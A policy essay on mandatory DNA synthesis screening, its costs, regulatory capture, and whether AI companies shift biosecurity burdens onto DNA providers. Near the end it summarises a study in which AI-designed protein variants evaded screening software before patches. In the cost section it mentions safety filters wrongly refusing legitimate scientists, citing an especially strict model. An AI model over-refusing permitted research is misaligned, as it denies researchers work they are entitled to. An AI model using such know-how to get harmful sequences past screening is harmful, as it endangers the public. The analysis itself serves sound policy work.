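Some small companies can handle the cost of screening better than this suggests. Hovde and colleagues note that many specialize in long or difficult sequences, which sell for more. They also tend to work closely with each customer, so they already know who is buying and why. A regulator could accept a short record of that relationship instead of requiring a system designed for thousands of anonymous orders. The cost would probably be hardest on small sellers of ordinary DNA, which have neither high prices nor many orders to cover their fixed costs.

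Small providers can also pay an outside firm to handle both sequence and customer checks. S. 3741, a U.S. Senate bill, would help them by having the Commerce Department offer technical assistance on request, including with ambiguous orders. The bill's exemptions for harmless products would also help, although its maximum damages are the same for small and large companies. Weathers has proposed workshops and a help desk for small and medium-sized providers.

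Nobody knows how many companies would have to start screening. RAND cites an IBBIS map of 1,000 DNA synthesis companies in 81 countries. IBBIS could confirm that 69 of them screened and 16 did not, and the practices of the rest were largely unknown.

### Why established providers want a mandate

The large providers already pay for screening. Five companies (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist Bioscience, IDT and Eurofins) earn roughly 45 to 50 percent of the world's gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the IGSC. A law would add some paperwork and audits for them, but it would stop rivals that don't screen from undercutting them.

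Providers have few other ways to recover what they spend on screening. Screening protects the public, but most customers get nothing extra for the higher price. If someone misused DNA that a provider had sold, investigators might struggle to trace it back to the company. IFP argues that providers won't screen unless they have to, because screening has a real cost and brings them almost no private benefit.

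Federal funding rules have put pressure on some providers to screen. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. A mandate would extend that pressure to the rest of the US market. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) values the US market at $1.6 billion in 2024.

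Foreign competition gives American providers another reason to support a mandate. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. By January 2026, only one Chinese provider had declared that it complied with the US screening Framework, although some others belonged to the IGSC. A mandate would help American providers whether their Chinese competitors started screening or stopped selling to US customers.

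Industry representatives also worry that even a near miss involving synthetic DNA could damage the reputation of every provider, including those that had screened properly.

These interests create a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out new ones. Hopkins lists this among the main challenges for screening policy. Hovde and colleagues find it largely unpersuasive. They argue that the big providers compete fiercely, that screening tools are cheap or free, and that the advantages of large-scale manufacturing already keep new companies out of the bulk market more than screening does.

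They are probably right about software. Their argument is weaker for audits and customer checks, where large companies do have lower costs per order. The danger depends on details such as how often small providers need an audit and who pays, so legislators should be cautious when the largest providers offer to help write those rules.

### The companies that sell screening

Hovde and colleagues name three established sellers of screening services: Battelle, a research organization; Aclid, which endorsed S. 3741; and RTX BBN, part of the defense contractor RTX. A mandate would give them customers who currently have no reason to buy. Battelle has long promoted screening. In *Why Do Some Organizations Screen DNA Voluntarily?*, a post on Battelle's website, Rao (2020) called checking orders before shipment "an imperative" and then advertised Battelle's UltraSEQ screening software.

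New companies would benefit too. Several researchers told Hovde and colleagues that they wanted to sell improved screening tools, but that uncertainty about future rules made it harder to raise money. Hopkins recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry as part of a national policy.

The free tools limit how much these firms can charge for basic sequence checks. The firms can earn more from customer checks, expert review and keeping a provider's records ready for an audit, which are also the services a small provider is most likely to need.

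### What AI companies spend on their own safeguards

AI companies already pay for biological safeguards, whether or not the screening bills pass. Their main running cost is filtering questions and answers. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that an experimental set of filters against weapons questions added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run its model. The cost has since fallen, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote that the filters for biological weapons made up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of the company's models.

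At 5 percent, a developer would spend $50 million on filters for every $1 billion it spent running those models. For a large developer with an assumed running cost of $6 billion, the filters would cost $300 million, roughly what RAND expects all the providers serving the EU to pay for mandatory screening in an average year.

Filters also turn away legitimate users. Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, and in January 2026 the company reported a newer design that blocked only 0.05 percent. These averages are low partly because most people never ask a chatbot about viruses. Scientists who do will be refused far more often, especially by a model as strict as Claude Fable 5. They lose time, and the AI company may lose a customer or have to pay someone to review applications for special access.

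Staff costs are harder to estimate because AI companies don't usually report biosecurity salaries separately. Assuming fifty specialists at an annual cost of $500,000 each, including benefits and overheads, the total would be $25 million a year. Some of the tests are quite cheap. The seven experts who examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI spent at most 35 hours on it in total. A long laboratory trial with novices costs much more, but its funders can split the cost and several companies can use the results.

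A law that only required developers to run such tests would therefore add little cost for companies that already run them. The cost could rise sharply if a model had to pass before release, because a failure would delay income from a model the company had already paid to train. Anthropic faced a similar loss when it had to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

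## The argument that AI companies shift the burden

AI companies say their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they ask the DNA industry to guard against it. DNA providers and their customers would pay for a screening law, which would cost AI companies almost nothing. The obvious criticism is that AI companies are shifting the burden by asking others to pay for or carry out protection against a risk that AI companies themselves create or increase.

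The criticism is partly right about who pays, but the claim that the companies use DNA screening to avoid rules of their own is much weaker.

### Who makes the argument

No prominent critic appears to have published the whole argument. David Relman, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and Geoff Ralston, who founded the Safe AI Fund, came closest. Both signed the June 2026 letter and want mandatory screening, but they said that AI companies must also act, according to Wired's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons* (2026).

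In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued more broadly that liability law could make AI developers take proper account of the risks they create for other people. If he is right, a developer can't meet its responsibilities just by supporting rules for DNA companies.

The full argument would need four premises:

1. AI models enlarge the risk of a biological attack.
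2. The companies' requests place duties on others.
3. Those duties cost the companies little.
4. The requests displace or delay duties on AI developers.

A company could fit the first three descriptions and still act responsibly if it also accepted duties of its own. The criticism therefore depends mostly on the claim that companies' advocacy displaces those duties, and no published critic seems to have supported that claim with evidence.

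### How much of the risk comes from AI

The best support for the premise that AI increases the risk comes from the companies themselves. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have treated their newest models as if they could help a novice make a biological weapon, although studies of whether AI gives novices such help have had mixed results.

Supporters of screening correctly reply that the case for it is older than these models. Private groups were developing screening software by the mid-2000s, according to Epstein and colleagues. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point where a customer orders synthetic DNA, as Hopkins recounts. In 2017 Canadian researchers used $100,000 of mail-order DNA, and no chatbot, to recreate horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox.

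DNA has also become much cheaper. IFP estimates that the genetic material for poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 in 2026. Cheap DNA would make screening more important even if AI stopped improving, and providers profit from selling it, so it is fair to ask them to carry part of the burden. James Diggans, who works for Twist Bioscience and chairs the board of the industry's screening consortium, accepts this. He told Wired that anyone with the technology to make DNA "should ensure that it's used responsibly", Quartz reported. The same principle would apply to a company whose model gives expert advice on viruses.

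The case for screening is old, but AI has still added to the burden. Hopkins counts 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. COVID-19 explains some of the increase, but so does AI, since President Biden's screening rules came out of an executive order on AI. Providers will also have to keep updating their software to recognize sequences that AI has redesigned. The charge of burden shifting is strongest for this extra cost, because providers wouldn't face it without AI.

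### Providers asked for the rule

A screening mandate would clearly place its duties on DNA providers and the makers of synthesis machines, not on AI developers.

But leading providers wanted this rule. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize the June letter, told Fortune (2026) that mandatory screening was "something the nucleic acid synthesis industry itself has called for". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told the White House that more than 30 leading providers, mostly American, had committed to screening voluntarily, and argued that the existing system "penalizes responsible actors who invest in safety". Twist endorsed S. 3741 four months before the heads of the AI companies signed their letter, so they almost certainly didn't force the idea on Twist.

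This reply is less convincing for the others who would bear the burden. Providers that don't screen haven't asked for a mandate, and neither have most of the laboratories that would face extra questions and delays. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) warned that a mandate could also hurt providers that do screen, if customers switched to cheaper companies abroad. However, S. 3741 would also cover foreign companies' sales to US customers.

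It is also true that the requests place little burden on AI companies, which is a good reason not to give them much credit for signing a letter. But that doesn't make screening a bad policy, and a legislator who thinks its benefits exceed its costs should support the bill regardless of who else supports it.

### Screening also covers other companies' models

The best reply to the charge that AI companies shift the burden is that OpenAI and Anthropic can't control models they didn't build. Even perfect safeguards on ChatGPT and Claude wouldn't prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A DNA provider, however, can check an order whichever model the buyer used.

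Several people associated with open models signed the FAI letter, including Nathan Lambert, Aviya Skowron and Ben Brooks. They have their own reason to favor screening, since it reduces the risk without restricting who can publish a model. That preference is reasonable, but it could become an argument against any rules for open models. Screening doesn't remove the need for developers of these models to act, because they can still test them before release and leave dangerous material out of the training data.

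### Whether screening has displaced other duties

OpenAI's record doesn't fit the displacement theory well, because its support for DNA screening rules and its support for AI regulation grew at roughly the same time. In 2025, when OpenAI was asking for relief from state AI laws, it said very little about DNA screening. It backed a screening law in June 2026, the same week it published a plan for the federal government to vet AI models. Gizmodo described the plan as more stringent than the one in a recent order from President Trump. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for binding rules on companies like itself.

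This is decent evidence against a deliberate trade, but it doesn't prove good faith. Publishing a plan also takes little effort, and Congress hasn't passed either kind of law. Anthropic has a longer record of supporting duties on itself, including California's SB 53 and a legal power for the government to block unsafe models.

The argument fits Google better. In March 2025 Google argued that AI developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers, and in June 2026 the head of Google DeepMind signed the letter asking Congress to make DNA providers screen. If both requests became law, the burden would shift to providers, who would have a legal duty to help prevent an attack, while the developer whose model assisted the attacker might have no liability. However, Google made the requests 15 months apart and didn't present them as a package.

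Screening could also unintentionally delay other rules. Congress has little time for technology bills, and legislators who have voted for DNA screening may feel that they have dealt with AI and biological weapons. Wentzel called screening "noncontroversial", which helps it win votes but also makes it tempting to pass a screening bill and postpone a harder one. So far this is only a possibility, because the screening bills have stalled too.

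### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The law and economics scholar Guido Calabresi argued that responsibility for preventing an accident should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, even if another party is more to blame.

In biology, one company might supply the AI model, another the DNA and a third the laboratory. Each knows something the others don't, as NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) points out. The developer knows what its model can do, for example, while the laboratory controls the experiment. It therefore makes more sense to look for the cheapest avoider of each problem than to choose one company to handle all of them:

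| Duty | Who can do it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a DNA order and its buyer | The DNA provider | It already has the sequence and the customer's details |
| Refusing dangerous questions and watching for misuse | The company running the AI model | It can see the conversation and change the model |
| Warning providers about new ways AI could defeat screening | The AI developer | It tests the model before anyone else can use it |
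| Controlling benchtop synthesizers | The manufacturer | It can build in protections before selling the machine |
| Finding orders split among providers | A shared system with government backing | No single provider can see all the orders |
| Preparing for outbreaks | Governments | Everyone benefits, whatever caused the outbreak |

This mostly supports what the companies requested. An AI company would find it very hard to check DNA orders because it usually doesn't know what its users buy. But the table also gives AI developers duties that the June letter leaves out, including warning providers.

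Two precautions can also be worth having when one is clearly cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of attack causes $100 million of expected harm a year. AI safeguards would cost $10 million and prevent 60 percent of the harm, while DNA screening would cost $15 million and prevent 50 percent. If the two work independently, the results are:

| Precaution | Remaining harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost to society |
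|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| AI safeguards only | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| DNA screening only | $50 million | $15 million | $65 million |
| Both | $20 million | $25 million | $45 million |

The AI company is the cheapest avoider here, but society does best with both AI safeguards and screening. If the attackers all use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the AI company's $10 million prevents no harm, and screening alone is the best choice. If AI safeguards instead prevent 90 percent of the harm, screening would cost $15 million and prevent only another $5 million in harm, so safeguards alone are best. How much providers should do therefore depends partly on how well AI companies' safeguards work and on how many attackers can avoid those companies' models.

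DNA providers are best placed to screen orders, but that doesn't mean they have to pay for it. AI companies could help fund free screening tools, independent tests of providers or a system for finding split orders. The June signatories didn't offer such funding, which would answer the burden-shifting charge much better than another letter. The DNA industry should still pay most of the cost, since people could misuse its products without AI.

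Liability could also make AI developers pay. NTI notes that people who know they can be held responsible have a reason to take precautions. But it adds that a biological accident or attack can harm people in several countries, and that some losses may appear only later, without a clear cause. A court might never establish which model or provider helped the attacker, and no company could pay for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. Liability would therefore work better alongside safety rules than in place of them.

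### Burden shifting is different from regulatory capture

Some criticism of the letter is about regulatory capture. Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* (2026), an unsigned summary of opposing views, describes a suspicion that mandatory screening is "a power grab by the biggest AI players" and would crush smaller companies with compliance costs.

Regulatory capture makes little sense as a criticism of AI companies, because OpenAI doesn't compete with small DNA providers and a screening law would not raise costs for a small AI developer. If there is a danger of capture, it comes from the large DNA providers.

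Layered defense is harder to distinguish from burden shifting because both involve an AI company asking another industry to act, but in layered defense the company also maintains its own protections. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative and signed the letter, calls screening critical but says it is not the only guardrail to rely on (Wormuth). *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends both better screening and government tests of AI tools for biological design. IFP, the letter's other organizer, also published a call for controls on biological AI models, among other safeguards. The people behind the screening campaign generally see screening as one of several layers, although the letter asks only for screening.

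### How well screening works

Screening protects people only if enough providers do it and do it well. In one published set of test purchases, 36 of 38 providers shipped DNA fragments that together were enough to produce the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. This result is less alarming if the buyer looked trustworthy, since a provider can have good reason to sell such DNA to a legitimate laboratory.

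The IFP essay gives a first-hand account of a provider sending a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a shared office without asking any questions. The fragment was not dangerous by itself, but a careful provider should have asked about the address, because a shared office is an unusual place to send it.

IFP also describes a 2025 study suggesting that many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. People in the field argued a lot about the study's methods. IFP says that three unpublished studies support the general conclusion, and that some companies claiming to screen did it badly. IFP's authors, who work for Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on screening, helped with one of these studies and reviewed evidence from the other two. There are good reasons to keep the details secret, but outsiders cannot check the results.

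NIST's tests under the November 2026 policy should make such failures easier to find. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a separate plan to test how companies handle both sequences and customers and to report anonymized results. Anonymity should make companies more willing to take part, but it also means customers won't learn which companies did badly.

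A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in 2025 tested whether AI could help dangerous sequences get past screening. The team produced more than 76,000 AI-designed variants of 72 dangerous proteins, and commercial screening software did not reliably detect them. The researchers warned the industry confidentially, and some suppliers patched or rebuilt their systems. Detection of the potentially functional variants then rose to about 97 percent, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*.

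The researchers did not make any of the dangerous proteins, so the study doesn't show that the missed variants would have worked. IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when scientists tested them. That is reassuring about the AI design tools from around 2023 that the study used, but much less so about newer ones. Microsoft, an AI company, also did something useful for screening by helping to find a weakness and warning the people who could fix it before telling the public.

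IFP and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande have modeled how protection grows as more providers screen. In the model, the authorities may stop an attacker before any order is placed. Otherwise, the attacker may find a provider that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. Raising the share of providers that screen from 10 to 20 percent hardly helps, because the attacker can easily go elsewhere. Protection improves rapidly once more than 50 or 60 percent screen, which helps explain Sentinel's target of 80 percent. This is a strong argument for a mandate, since a slow voluntary increase would achieve little until most providers screened.

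The model also relies on assumptions about how easily screening deters attackers and how often the police catch them, with little evidence for either. IFP supports its view of deterrence by comparing screening with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison offers limited support because, in IFP's own model, screening at very low coverage does almost nothing. LoJack led police to thieves who had already taken a car, while an attacker who finds one careless DNA provider may never attract attention.

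RAND's estimate that a European mandate would stop 35 percent of attacks is a better guide to what one government's law can achieve. Stopping that share would be a large benefit for a fairly cheap policy, but other defenses would still have to stop most attacks.

### What screening cannot reach

DNA screening does nothing about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though AI companies usually list them with biological ones. It also can't stop someone who already has a live pathogen. IFP considers live pathogens about as important to control as synthetic DNA, because a person who has one doesn't need to build it from its genetic sequence. A state weapons program could probably make its own DNA, so screening is also a weak defense against the more advanced threats that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about at their higher risk levels.

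Benchtop synthesizers are another gap, and in June 2026 IFP wrote that nobody in the world was working full-time on securing them. Short strands of DNA are also hard to screen, because up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and because a short strand reveals less about what the buyer plans to do. SecureDNA's software can screen pieces as short as 30 letters with few false alarms, but it doesn't solve the problem of buyers splitting orders among providers.

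Members of Congress raised that problem in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2024). They called for a secure database where companies could share information about suspicious orders, and a confidential federal database of dangerous sequences. The system for sharing information about orders is still at an early stage.

A US law would also have limited reach abroad. Hopkins estimates that it could affect about half of the world's orders, because foreign companies want American customers. About a third of gene-length providers are in China, which has no national screening policy, although large Chinese companies such as BGI say they screen. The European Union's proposal could help close the gap. It would allow fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue, which a large provider would find much harder to ignore than the $750,000 maximum in S. 3741.

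AI companies have a particular responsibility for the weaknesses of list-based screening, because progress in AI is making it less reliable.

### Evidence that would show displacement

The clearest evidence would be a company telling legislators that a DNA screening law makes some duty on AI developers unnecessary. No company appears to have said this in public. A company could say it in private meetings, but federal lobbying disclosures would not show this, since they list the bills a company lobbied on but not what its lobbyists said. Letters to legislators, draft amendments or accounts from congressional staff would be more informative.

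Other signs would be easier to see from outside:

- **A trade.** A company supports mandatory DNA screening in exchange for weaker rules on AI models, or for protection from liability when customers misuse them.
- **Weaker safeguards.** A developer relaxes its biological filters or raises its threshold for dangerous models, and cites better DNA screening as the reason.
- **Unequal effort.** A company's lobbyists work hard for S. 3741 while its money and staff go into stopping bills that would bind AI developers.
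- **Withheld warnings.** A developer finds that its model can get dangerous sequences past screening and doesn't tell the providers.

Some of these could have innocent explanations. For example, a developer might relax a filter because it was blocking vaccine researchers, or a company could oppose a badly written AI bill while supporting a better one. A pattern across several bills would be more convincing than any single decision.

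In 2027, the new Congress may consider both a DNA screening bill and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. If a company campaigns for the DNA bill and tries to weaken the FRONTIER Act's requirements on testing or outside audits, the charge that it is shifting the burden will become much more credible.
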